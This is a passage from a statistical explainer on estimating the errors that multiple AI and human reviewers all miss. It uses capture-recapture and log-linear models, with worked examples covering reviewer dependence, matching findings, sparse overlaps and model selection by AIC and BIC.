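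|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, software material | 150 | 56 and 64 | 35 | 41% | 3.7 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude, second and third runs, same material | 150 | 37 and 29 | 21 | 47% | 17 | 6 | 105 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, news articles | 43 | 24 and 33 | 20 | 54% | 2.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Checking program and GPT-5.6 Terra, data tables | 140 | 92 and 65 | 45 | 40% | 1.3 | 21 | 28 |

The estimates use the Lincoln–Petersen method. The two Claude runs have a lower Jaccard overlap than the pair that reviewed news articles, but their odds ratio is seven times as high. High recall increases the overlap even between independent reviewers. Two independent reviewers have a Jaccard overlap of 33% if each finds 50% of the errors, and 67% if each finds 80%.

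The news articles come from a smaller test by Song, who used 12 articles and 43 errors that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had identified. Each reviewer's finds combine three runs, so the odds ratio compares two sets of three reviews, not two single reviews. The last pair comes from Dong, who planted faults such as mixed units or swapped columns in scientific data tables. One reviewer was a program written from the tables' documentation, and the other was a model that read each table four times. Their odds ratio is the closest to 1, probably because they work so differently. For example, the model flagged none of the duplicated rows but caught some values in the wrong units that the program missed.

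*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) is the fullest record of several models reviewing real code. From April to June 2026, a software team had two to four models independently review each piece of code, and a person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed defects in 18 pieces of code, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, and 24 by three or four. The median Jaccard overlap between models was about 37%.

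Strongly dependent reviewers can still produce many single finds, so these are weaker evidence than Stone suggests in taking them as a sign that different providers' models have largely uncorrelated errors. In Song's experiment, Claude's second and third runs had an odds ratio of 17, yet 24 of the 45 errors they found between them (53%) turned up in only one run. Stone's share is 56%, though the comparison is loose because that share mixes pieces with different numbers of reviewers.

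Stone's data cannot yield an odds ratio, because the models themselves found almost all of the confirmed defects. Stone acknowledges that nobody counted the defects that every model missed. The recalls also refer to different pieces of code. GPT-5.5's 59.5% is out of 111 defects and Kimi k2.6's 47.0% is out of 100, and the two sets only partly overlap. The records come from a single organisation, and a Claude model that was one of the reviewers helped draft the answer key. The study does show that one model's review of this code missed many defects that another model found.

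Dependence between reviewers is hard to measure on easy material. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test with 114 bugs in hardware designs, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one bug and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four. With so few misses, one more or one fewer shared miss would completely change the odds ratio.

### Earlier verdicts, AI help and escalation

Influence between reviewers can increase their overlap, as when a reviewer sees an earlier verdict and tends to confirm it, or reduce it, as when a reviewer is told to report only new errors. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which later models could read earlier models' conclusions and did nothing but agree with them, but does not rely on the result because it comes from another unreviewed preprint.

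Dong's work includes a case in which one reviewer influenced another and the faults were known. An automatic check compared the numbers in 74 faulty scientific reports with their sources and caught 49 of the faults. The model auditor flagged the same 49 and 23 more, but its prompt contained the check's findings, so nobody can tell how many of the 49 it would have noticed by itself. Because the check found nothing that the model missed, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the remaining faults is zero. Two faults actually remained, so the error was small here, but the estimate would have been zero however many remained.

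A human who works with AI help picks up some of the model's finds and some of its misses. In the example batch, C working alone found 280 of A's 600 errors and 100 that A missed. Suppose C sees A's flags while reading and accepts half of the 320 that C would otherwise have missed. C's finds rise from 380 to 540. A and C together still miss the same 300 errors, but their odds ratio rises from 2.6 to about 8.3, and the estimated number missed by both falls from 114 to 36. If C used A's flags to decide which passages needed no further reading, C would also lose some independent finds. The dependence would turn negative only if C deliberately skipped the errors A had flagged and reported others.

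Escalation rules determine which errors a later reviewer can find. Dong's audit system has a setting that sends a model's flag to a person when no automatic check supports it. Suppose C reviews only A's flags in this way and confirms 280 errors. C cannot find anything that A missed, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 600 × 280 / 280 = 600, which is A's own count. The estimate would be 600 however many errors C confirmed, and it implies that A missed none, although A missed 400.

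A rule that sends C only the items on which A and B disagree has less predictable effects. A and B disagree about 300 of the errors in the example batch, and C would find 120 of these. The odds ratio would then be 1.4 for A and C (positive dependence) and 0.46 for B and C (negative dependence), and the estimates of the total number of errors from these pairs would be 900 and 1,500, respectively. C would never see the 300 errors that A and B both missed, including 60 that C would otherwise have found.

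Kohli's data show that agreement among models is a poor reason to skip human review. The nine judges gave a unanimous label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. A rule that escalates only disagreements would send none of those 29 to a person. One remedy is to send the later reviewer a random sample of the items the earlier tier passed. Errors found in that sample would give some information about what the earlier tier misses.

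### Pairs of a human and a model

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have humans and models review the same known errors, and those below do not report how many errors both missed. Separate detection rates are not enough to determine that number. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained planted errors. GPT-4, now an old model, caught 82.7% of the errors, and senior radiologists caught 89.3%. GPT-4 and a radiologist with that detection rate could both miss anywhere from 0% to 10.7% of the errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.9%.

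*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on proposed changes to the instruction files of coding agents, about which human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns. The best of the three raised 3.9% of these concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%. Because the set includes only concerns that humans raised, it can't be used to count the errors that only the models found or the errors that humans and models both missed.

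The same counts show that the three AI reviewers were strongly dependent on each other within this set of human concerns. They raised 75, 62 and 25 of the concerns, 132 different ones in total, with 3 common to all three. These numbers imply that the overlaps between pairs of reviewers add up to 33. For independent reviewers with such low recalls, the total would be about 4.

The dependence between human and model reviewers may be weaker because they focus on different faults. In the same study, 24.6% of the human comments concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. Formatting made up 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones. A team that counts both kinds of fault as errors could find a low odds ratio between a human and a model, perhaps even one below 1. A team that counts only missing content would probably find that both reviewers have trouble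 finding the same gaps.

Large differences between human and model findings are hard to interpret when the true errors are unknown. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in five countries where clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) had four usability specialists and two models inspect one software prototype. The models reported many defects that no specialist had seen, but also more false positives. Nobody knew how many defects the prototype had, so the number missed by both specialists and models is unknown, as it is in the clinical study.

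Matching errors between reviewers adds to the problem. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models and crowd workers marked faulty passages in texts. Even the model annotations that the researchers judged correct had only 24% character overlap with the human ones under a strict criterion, and 51% under a softer one. Part of that gap could come from models and people noticing different faults, and part could come from them marking the same fault in different places.

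People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because Kohli drew their labels at random from a pool of 100 per item, which removes any influence between annotators, and used the majority of the same pool to define the correct answer.

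## Fitting pairwise dependence with three or more reviewers

Adding a third reviewer reveals part of the dependence between the other two, and log-linear models use this information to correct the estimate. These models rely only on the counts in the overlap table, so the counts have to be right before fitting.

### Preparing the overlap table

The analyst has to match findings by what they describe, because a count doesn't show which errors were found. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, when the prompt stated how many errors a passage contained. Its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20.

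Location helps match reviewers' comments, but two reviewers can object to different things in the same paragraph. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a language model rates whether a reviewer's explanation identifies a planted error, and ratings above a cutoff count as a match. A strict cutoff will miss some true matches, and a lenient one will merge different errors. Human and AI reviewers in that study mostly flagged different paragraphs, so even a few wrong matches would matter.

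Failed matches can hide dependence as well as raise the estimate. Suppose the analyst fails to recognise C's description of 40 of the 200 errors that all three reviewers found in the example batch. The number found by all three falls to 160, "A and B only" rises to 240, and "C only" rises from 60 to 100. C now appears to have found 40% of the errors found by both models, by A but not B, and by B but not A, so C looks independent of both models. C actually found 50% of the errors that both models found and only 20% of those that both missed. The all-pairs estimate, derived below, rises from 135 missed errors to 150, still far below the true 240.

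Merging different errors usually lowers the estimate. For example, if the analyst merges 20 errors that only C found with 20 others that only A and B found, the estimate falls from 135 to 110. With three reviewers, though, either kind of matching mistake can shift the estimate in the other direction. If very few errors are common to all three, a failed match among those few can lower the all-pairs estimate.

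Fifty false alarms from A alone would raise the estimated total from 895 to 1,001, almost exactly the true figure. This would be a coincidence, because 50 of the 810 listed findings would not be errors and the estimate of 191 missed errors would still be too low. A false alarm that exactly two reviewers share lowers the all-pairs estimate, because it adds to their overlap.

Agreement between reviewers does not prove that a finding is real. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in which AI reviewers rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Ten AI agents assigned to check a supposed weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, unanimously confirmed it, but another agent compiled the software and ran a test that showed the weakness did not exist. The agents also unanimously rejected a finding in another program that later received an official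 vulnerability number. Discarding true errors that only one reviewer found lowers the estimate.

Verification takes less work if one reviewer never raises false alarms. Ballerini, in *Capture-recapture models for official statistics in presence of out-of-scope units*, points out that if a list has no false entries, the entries it shares with other lists are also genuine. If C were that reliable, the team would need to check only the 380 findings from A and B that C did not report.

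The team must verify every reviewer's findings by the same rule. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine outputs from people and models selecting studies for a literature review. The researchers could confirm a study as eligible only if at least one of four original workflows had selected it, so an eligible study that appeared only in the other five outputs could never enter the table. In the example batch, a team that verified only what A or B had flagged would lose all 60 errors that only C found, and the all-pairs estimate of missed errors would drop to zero.

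Every reviewer must also have had the chance to examine every item. Suppose two independent reviewers with detection rates of 60% and 50% each skip a quarter of a batch with 1,000 errors. If they skip different quarters, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 1,125. If they skip the same quarter, it is 750, the number of errors in the part they read. The simplest remedy is to build the table only from material that everyone read. A limit on comments can also keep detected errors out of the table. Two systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* report only their 5 to 10 highest-priority comments on each paper, so they may have detected errors that they didn't list.

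Some statistical methods account for matching errors in the estimate. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) proposes a method for two lists that does not require a final decision on which records match. Zult et al. (2019) add a correction for matching errors to log-linear models with any number of lists and test it on simulated data. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) avoids checking matches by hand, but its version for dependent lists requires very few false matches and does not yet provide confidence intervals. These methods are designed for records such as census entries. For a few hundred free-text findings, checking matches by hand is probably easier and safer.

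### The log-linear model for three reviewers

A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected number of errors with each detection pattern as a sum of terms. Let a be 1 if A found an error and 0 if A missed it, and define b and c in the same way for B and C. If m is the expected number of errors with a given pattern, the full model is

log m = θ0 + θA × a + θB × b + θC × c + θAB × ab + θAC × ac + θBC × bc + θABC × abc.

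Each θ (theta) is an unknown number, and a term drops out when any of its reviewers missed the error. For errors that only A and B found, a and b are 1 and c is 0, which leaves log m = θ0 + θA + θB + θAB. For errors that all the reviewers missed, only θ0 remains, so the expected number of these errors, which is what we want to estimate, is e to the power θ0.

Raising e to the power of each other term turns it into odds or an odds ratio. The right-hand column uses the true count of 240 missed errors, which the reviewers do not know:

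| Term | Meaning after raising e to its power | Example batch |
|---|---|---|
| θ0 | Expected number missed by all | 240 |
| θA | Odds that A finds an error, if B and C miss it | 120 / 240 = 0.5 |
| θB | Odds that B finds an error, if A and C miss it | 60 / 240 = 0.25 |
| θC | Odds that C finds an error, if A and B miss it | 60 / 240 = 0.25 |
| θAB | Odds ratio of A and B among errors C missed | 6.7 |
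| θAC | Odds ratio of A and C among errors B missed | 2.7 |
| θBC | Odds ratio of B and C among errors A missed | 2.7 |
| θABC | Odds ratio of A and B among errors C found, divided by their odds ratio among errors C missed | 3.75 / 6.7 = 0.56 |

The terms θAB, θAC and θBC are the pairwise interactions. As Binette and Steorts explain, each measures how the odds that one reviewer finds an error depend on whether the other found it, with the remaining reviewers' results held fixed. This is why the odds ratio for A and B is 6.7 here but 6 in the earlier table, which ignored C's findings. If every interaction is zero, the reviewers are independent. Chatterjee and Bhuyan instead code the terms so that the values for finding and missing an error sum to zero, which changes the individual θ values but not the estimate of missed errors.

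The full model has eight unknowns, but three reviewers supply only seven counts. *Investigation and estimation of the prevalence of drug addicts in Xichang, china*, which describes the model for three sources, concludes that the three-way interaction cannot be measured. The all-pairs model therefore sets this interaction, θABC, to zero and keeps the other terms. According to Jones and colleagues, some simple patterns of referral between three sources need only pairwise terms, but others create a three-way interaction.

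With t reviewers, there are 2ᵗ − 1 observed patterns. The all-pairs model has 1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 parameters: one for the number missed by all, one for each reviewer, and one for each pair.

| Reviewers | Observed patterns | All-pairs parameters | Spare counts | Possible choices of pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 | 15 | 1,024 |

With three reviewers, the all-pairs model can fit any seven positive counts exactly, so the counts can't be used to test it. With four reviewers, there are four more counts than parameters, which allows some test of whether pairwise terms are enough to fit the data.

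### Deriving the all-pairs estimate

Among the errors that C found, we can count all four combinations of A and B's results. A and B both found 200 of these errors, A but not B found 80, B but not A found 40, and neither found 60. Their odds ratio among C's finds is (200 × 60) / (80 × 40) = 3.75. Two reviewers could not calculate this ratio from their own findings alone, because they could not count the errors they both missed.

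Setting θABC to zero means assuming that the odds ratio between A and B is 3.75 among the errors C missed, the same as among those C found. Of the errors C missed, A and B both found 200, A alone found 120, and B alone found 60. The estimate for the number of errors all three missed is therefore 3.75 × 120 × 60 / 200 = 135.

To write this as a general formula, let three digits show whether A, B and C found the error, so that n₁₁₀ is the number found by A and B only. Equal odds ratios require

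(n₁₁₁ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁) = (n₁₁₀ × n₀₀₀) / (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀),

and solving for the number missed by all gives

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

For the example batch this is (200 × 120 × 60 × 60) / (200 × 80 × 40) = 135. The formula is symmetric in the three reviewers, so starting from A's or B's finds instead of C's gives the same result.

The estimated total is 760 + 135 = 895. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from A and B alone was 750, so the three-reviewer model removes a little over half of the shortfall from 1,000. The estimated total is still 105 errors too low, and the estimate of missed errors is only 56% of the true number.

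### Estimates from the eight pairwise models

An analyst can include or omit each of the three pairwise terms, which gives eight models. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, fitted these eight log-linear models to records from three sources. Omitting a term assumes that the two reviewers it links are independent given the third reviewer's result.

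The independence model omits all three terms. The share of errors missed by all must then equal the product of the shares that A, B and C each missed:

(N − 760) / N = (N − 600) / N × (N − 500) / N × (N − 380) / N

The solution is a total of about 799, or 39 missed errors.

A model with one interaction lets two reviewers depend on each other in any way and assumes that the third is independent of both. With only the AB term, the estimate is the same as if A and B were one reviewer compared with C. A or B found 700 errors, and C found 380, including 320 of those 700, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 700 × 380 / 320 ≈ 831. The three reviewers found 760 errors, so they missed an estimated 71.

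With two interactions, only the pair whose term is missing is independent. If the model includes AB and AC, then B and C are independent among the errors that A missed. B found 100 of those, C found 100, and both found 40. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives a total of 250, of which B and C together found 160, so all three reviewers missed an estimated 90 errors.

| Pairwise terms | Formula for the number missed by all | Missed | Total | Standard error |
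|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equation above | 39 | 799 | 8 |
| AB | n₀₀₁ × (n₁₁₀ + n₁₀₀ + n₀₁₀) / (n₁₁₁ + n₁₀₁ + n₀₁₁) | 71 | 831 | 14 |
| AC | n₀₁₀ × (n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀ + n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₁ + n₁₁₀ + n₀₁₁) | 35 | 795 | 8 |
| BC | n₁₀₀ × (n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀ + n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₁ + n₁₁₀ + n₁₀₁) | 40 | 800 | 8 |
| AB and AC | n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ / n₀₁₁ | 90 | 850 | 24 |
| AB and BC | n₁₀₀ × n₀₀₁ / n₁₀₁ | 90 | 850 | 20 |
| AC and BC | n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ / n₁₁₀ | 36 | 796 | 9 |
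| AB, AC and BC | Product formula above | 135 | 895 | 42 |
| True value | | 240 | 1,000 | |

The four models without the AB term give estimates of 35 to 40 missed errors. They leave out the dependence between the two model judges, which is the strongest in the batch. The four models with the AB term give estimates of 71 to 135. Adding only the AC term lowers the estimate from 39 to 35, so an extra term does not always raise it. The differences between the models' estimates are much larger than most of the standard errors, so the choice of model (covered in the next section) matters more here than chance variation.

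### Fitting the model by Poisson regression

Standard statistical software fits all of these models as Poisson regressions. The Poisson distribution describes how a count varies by chance around an expected value, with a variance equal to that value. The analyst enters one row for each of the seven observed patterns, with the count, the indicators a, b and c, and the product ab, ac or bc for each interaction in the model. For example, the row for errors that A and B found but C missed has a count of 200, a 1 for a, b and ab, and a 0 for the rest.

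The software searches for the θ values that make the observed counts most probable. In practice it maximises the log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is the sum of

n × log m − m

over the observed patterns, where n is the observed count and m the fitted one. The analyst reads off θ0, raises e to that power to get the number missed by all, and adds the number of errors found.

*Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) shows that the fit depends on the data only through a few totals. For the independence model, these are the 760 errors found altogether and the 600, 500 and 380 found by A, B and C respectively. The best fit reproduces these totals but can miss the individual counts. In the example batch, it predicts about 35 errors found by C alone, but the actual count is 60. It also predicts about 59 found by B and C but not A, but the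 actual count is 40. With the AB term added, the fit must also reproduce the 400 errors that A and B share. The all-pairs model has seven parameters and must match seven totals, so it reproduces every count.

The two-reviewer method is a special case of the same regression. Zult et al. relate the Lincoln–Petersen estimate to the fitted value from a Poisson regression with no interaction. Some statisticians prefer a likelihood that treats the total number of errors as fixed instead of letting it vary, but Binette and Steorts say the choice makes no important difference to the estimates.

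For four or more reviewers, the all-pairs model usually has no simple formula in the observed counts, so the software has to fit it by repeated approximation. Ballerini gives a rule for estimating the number of errors nobody found, which works for any number of reviewers if the highest-order interaction is zero. The estimate is the product of the fitted counts for all patterns in which an odd number of reviewers found the error, divided by the product of the fitted counts for all patterns in which a nonzero even number did. With three reviewers and all pairwise terms, the fitted counts equal the observed ones, and the rule becomes the product formula above.

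### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error of the estimated total combines two kinds of chance variation. The seven observed counts could have come out differently, which would have changed the estimate. The actual number of missed errors also varies around its expected value.

The relative variance of a Poisson count, its variance divided by the square of its expected value, is about 1 divided by the count. When independent counts are multiplied or divided, their relative variances approximately add up. For the all-pairs estimate in the example batch, the sum is

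1/200 + 1/200 + 1/80 + 1/120 + 1/40 + 1/60 + 1/60 = 0.0892.

Multiplying by 135² gives a variance of about 1,625 for the estimated number missed. The actual number missed adds a variance of about 135. The total variance is about 1,760, and its square root is 42. The same reasoning gives the usual variance formula for two reviewers.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 813 to 977 total errors. It excludes the true total of 1,000 because A and B depend on each other more strongly among the errors C missed than among those C found. None of the intervals from the seven simpler models reaches 1,000 either.

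Small counts contribute most of the uncertainty. The count of 40 errors found only by B and C accounts for more than a quarter of the 0.0892. In a batch one tenth the size, with all counts in the same proportions, the reviewers would find 76 errors and the estimated total would be 89.5, with an interval from 63 to 116. The lower end is impossible because the total can't be less than the 76 errors already found. Ballerini traces this kind of interval to a 1975 book by Bishop and colleagues, and notes Cormack's alternative, the profile likelihood interval. That interval includes every total under which the observed data remain reasonably probable, so it can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other.

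The all-pairs model can give a very wide interval on real data. Chatterjee and Bhuyan reproduce three lists of students from a 1995 outbreak of hepatitis A at a college in Taiwan. Blood tests identified 135 students, local doctors reported 122 and a questionnaire identified 126. Together the lists name 271 students, 28 of whom are on all three. The independence model gives a total of about 389 with a standard error of 22. The all-pairs model, which allows for every pairwise dependence, gives 1,313 with a standard error of 518, so its interval runs from about 300 to 2,330.

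The all-pairs estimate also tends to be slightly too high when the counts are small, even if its assumptions hold, because an unusually small count in the denominator raises the estimate more than an unusually large one lowers it. In the example batch, this bias is about 4%, or six errors. *Bias correction in multiple systems estimation* (Zult et al., 2025) extends Chapman's two-list correction to three or more lists. A simple version adds 1 to each count in the denominator and lowers the estimate from 135 to 129. Like Chapman's formula, it corrects only for small counts and does not remove any bias from the assumption about θABC.

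### Reviewers with no findings in common

More reviewers mean many more patterns, and some of them will be empty. The literature-review study with nine outputs had 316 confirmed studies and 511 possible patterns. Because 84 studies appeared in all nine outputs and 91 were missing from just one, at least 360 patterns must have been empty.

Empty cells can cause trouble for the product formula even with three reviewers. If B and C had some findings in common and A had found all of them too, n₀₁₁ would be zero and the estimate would be infinite. If no error were common to all three, n₁₁₁ would be zero and the estimate would be zero missed errors, however much each pair overlapped. If B and C had no findings in common, n₀₁₁ and n₁₁₁ would both be zero and the formula would give 0 / 0.

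Chan and colleagues studied this last case in lists of trafficking victims, where it is common. In data from New Orleans with eight lists and 185 people, 18 of the 28 pairs of lists had nobody in common. They suggest that two lists may not overlap because the design prevents it, because the lists are negatively dependent, or because the lists are so small that no overlap occurred by chance. All three reasons can apply to reviewers, especially specialists who divide the work.

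If the model includes an interaction for a pair with no overlap, its best-fitting value is minus infinity, because lowering it always brings the expected overlap closer to the observed zero and improves the fit. Ordinary software keeps lowering it until it reaches some limit. For one pair of lists in Dutch data, the software stopped at −20.79 and reported a standard error of 5,778 and a p-value of 0.997, which would suggest that the interaction is irrelevant.

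Chan and colleagues instead set the term to minus infinity, remove every pattern that contains both lists, and fit the remaining terms to the remaining counts. To see whether chance could explain the missing overlap, they fit the model without the interaction and calculate the expected overlap. If the expected overlap is 3, the probability of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. For the Dutch pair the probability was about 1 in 100,000, so the interaction was clearly needed. For two pairs in the British data it was 11% and 66%, so chance could explain the missing overlap.

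Even after this step, a model may have no usable estimate, so Chan and colleagues check two further conditions. The first is that a best-fitting set of parameters exists. To test this, they use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to make the smallest count as large as possible in a table with the same totals as the data. If the smallest count cannot be above zero, the estimate does not exist. The second condition is that only one set of parameters gives the best fit. If several do, they can imply different numbers of missed errors, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

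Their invented data set with three lists shows both failures. A alone has 40 cases, B alone has 30, C alone has 20, and A and B share 6. C shares none with either. The estimates below come from the formulas for the eight models:

| Pairwise terms | Result of the checks | Estimated missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | 443 |
| AC | Passes | 300 |
| BC | Passes | 333 |
| AC and BC | Passes | 200 |
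| AB | Estimate does not exist | – |
| AB and AC | Estimate does not exist | – |
| AB and BC | Estimate does not exist | – |
| AB, AC and BC | More than one solution | – |

The model with only the AB term fails the first check. There are 96 cases, and A or B has 76 of them, so C alone must have the other 20. Since C has only 20 cases, any table with these totals has zeros wherever C overlaps with A or B. The formula for this model divides by that overlap and gives infinity. The all-pairs model fails the second check because removing the patterns that contain A and C or B and C leaves four counts to estimate five parameters.

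A model can pass the checks and still give an unreliable estimate. The four models that pass give estimates of the number missed that range from 200 to 443, and all four depend on the six cases that A and B share.

Chan and colleagues prove that only the all-pairs model can fail the second check, and only if every group of three lists contains a pair with no overlap. With three reviewers, every pair must therefore share at least one finding. The first check then requires all seven counts to be above zero, which a team can see from the table. With more reviewers, the team needs software, and most standard packages do not check whether the estimate exists. Chan, Silverman and Vincent (2024) provide both checks in SparseMSE, a free R package. Its checkident function returns 0 if a model passes, 1 if the estimate does not exist, 2 if it is not unique and 3 if the model fails both checks.

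Merging reviewers with few findings can also reduce the number of empty cells. When Chan and colleagues combined the four smallest New Orleans lists into one, the estimate from the independence model rose only from 997 to 1,034, and the intervals were similar. Merging allows any dependence within the merged group but makes it impossible to measure. The model must still include a term for any dependence between the merged reviewer and the others.

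## Choosing between models and averaging over them

The eight pairwise models give estimates ranging from 35 to 135 missed errors using the same seven counts, so an analyst has to choose one model or combine several. Leaving out the interaction between two reviewers biases the estimate if they depend on each other. Including it usually widens the interval, because the model then has to estimate one more parameter from the same counts.

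In the example batch, the model with only the AB term underestimates the 240 missed errors by 169, with a standard error of 14. The all-pairs model underestimates them by 105, with a standard error of 42. The typical estimation error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, is about 169 for the first model and 113 for the second, so the extra interactions improve the estimate here. In a batch one tenth the size, with 24 missed errors, both models have a typical estimation error of about 17, because the bias shrinks in proportion to batch size while the standard error shrinks only with its square root. In still smaller batches, the simpler model does better.

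With real data, analysts can't make this comparison because the bias is unknown. Instead, they usually judge each model by how well it fits the observed counts.

### AIC and BIC

Two common criteria start from the deviance, which measures how far a model's fitted counts are from the observed ones:

deviance = 2 × the sum of n × log(n / m) over the observed patterns

As before, n is the observed count and m the fitted one. The all-pairs model reproduces all seven counts and has a deviance of zero. Since adding a term never raises the deviance, choosing by deviance alone would always lead to the largest model. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore add a penalty for each parameter. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, they are

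AIC = deviance + 2 × parameters

BIC = deviance + log(errors found) × parameters

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new counts from the same reviewers. BIC approximates how probable each model is, given the data. The natural logarithm of 760 is about 6.6, so in the example batch an extra interaction has to reduce the deviance by more than 6.6 to lower BIC, but only by more than 2 to lower AIC.

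The table gives AIC and BIC as differences from the all-pairs model, so a negative value means a better score than all-pairs.

| Pairwise terms | Parameters | Deviance | AIC difference | BIC difference | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 11.6 | 39 |
| AB | 5 | 6.9 | 2.9 | −6.3 | 71 |
| AC | 5 | 30.6 | 26.6 | 17.3 | 35 |
| BC | 5 | 31.4 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 40 |
| AB and AC | 6 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −1.2 | 90 |
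| AB and BC | 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −3.4 | 90 |
| AC and BC | 6 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 23.9 | 36 |
| AB, AC and BC | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 135 |

Both criteria rule out the four models without the AB term. Among the rest, the all-pairs model has the lowest AIC, and the model with only the AB term has the lowest BIC. An analyst using AIC would report 135 missed errors, and one using BIC would report 71.

Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023), in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*, point out that the sample size in BIC's penalty could be the number of cases or the number of observable patterns. They see no strong argument of principle for either and use the number of cases because it has become standard. Using the seven patterns as the sample size instead of the 760 errors lowers the penalty per parameter from 6.6 to 1.9, and the all-pairs model then has the lowest BIC too.

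The size of the batch also affects the choice. If the batch were three times as large, with the same proportions, the deviances would triple and the all-pairs model would have the lowest AIC and BIC. In a batch one tenth the size, the independence model would have the lowest BIC and estimate 4 missed errors, while the AB model would have the lowest AIC and estimate 7. The true number would be 24. The reviewers are just as dependent in the small batch, but the counts are too small to justify the extra terms. A low BIC for the independence model is therefore poor evidence that the reviewers are independent.

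### Stepwise selection

With many reviewers, there can be too many models to fit them all. Stepwise selection starts from the independence model and adds one interaction at a time, stopping when no remaining term has a p-value below a chosen threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong for the interaction if the term were zero. A likelihood-ratio test calculates it from the drop in deviance.

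Adding the AB term in the example batch reduces the deviance from 31.5 to 6.9, a drop that would happen by chance less than once in a million. The next best term, BC, reduces it by a further 3.7 (p = 0.054). An analyst with a threshold of 0.05 would leave BC out and report 71 missed errors. An analyst with a threshold of 0.10 would add BC, then AC (p = 0.072), and report 135.

Likelihood-ratio tests and information criteria are unreliable when lists hardly overlap. Chan and colleagues simulated three independent lists that caught 1%, 4% and 20% of about 1,000 people, so the first two would share 0.4 people on average. The drop in deviance did not follow the distribution the likelihood-ratio test assumes, though it did when each list caught 30%.

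Their own stepwise procedure takes the Poisson test they use for pairs of lists with no overlap and applies it to every pair. From simulations, they suggest a threshold of 0.02, or perhaps less when there are many lists. For the eight New Orleans lists of trafficking victims, the procedure includes one interaction at a threshold of 0.02 and estimates 1,184 victims, with an interval from 721 to 2,046. At 0.01 or below, it includes no interactions, so the estimate is that of the independence model, 997 (644 to 1,618).

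This procedure suits sparse lists better than it suits the example batch. The independence model predicts that A and B share about 375 errors, but they share 400. A Poisson count with a mean of 375 reaches 400 or more about 11% of the time, so the AB term would not enter, and the procedure would stop at the independence model, which estimates 39 missed errors. The Poisson test assumes the overlap has a standard deviation of about 19. The overlap varies much less than that once the numbers of errors A and B each found are fixed, which is why the likelihood-ratio test finds strong evidence for the AB term in the same counts.

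### Good fit and the number missed

All these methods score a model on the observed patterns, but the estimate depends on the pattern nobody observes. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, show that the model with the lowest AIC can give a poor estimate. They refitted models to data that Jones and colleagues had simulated for 200,000 people, with one source referring some of its cases to another. Of the eight pairwise models, the all-pairs model had by far the lowest AIC, 93, but estimated the total at 306,540. The independence model had the highest AIC, 51,619. Its estimate of 199,910 was almost exactly right, but by luck, since the sources were not independent.

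In a small example by Zhang and colleagues, two lists share 250 cases, the first has 500 more, and the second has 250 more. The first list caught exactly half of the second list's cases. A model in which the first list catches half of all cases fits these counts perfectly with one parameter fewer than the independence model, so it has the lowest AIC. It also implies that the first list caught half of the cases missing from the second list. The first list has 500 such cases, so the model puts another 500 on neither list. The data support the one-half rate only among the second list's cases. If the odds ratio between the lists were 1.75, 875 cases would be on neither list, and the three observed counts would be the same.

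Zhang and colleagues also drop the convention that a model with an interaction must include all of its lower-order terms, which raises the number of possible models for three lists from 8 to 127. In the data with 200,000 people, seven of these models reproduce every observed count and have the same AIC, but their estimates range from about 153,000 to 877,000. In a further simulation with a true total of 5,000, the model with the lowest AIC among the 127 usually gave an estimate of about 3,040. Among the standard eight, the all-pairs model had the lowest AIC in 996 of 1,000 runs, with an average estimate of 8,053.

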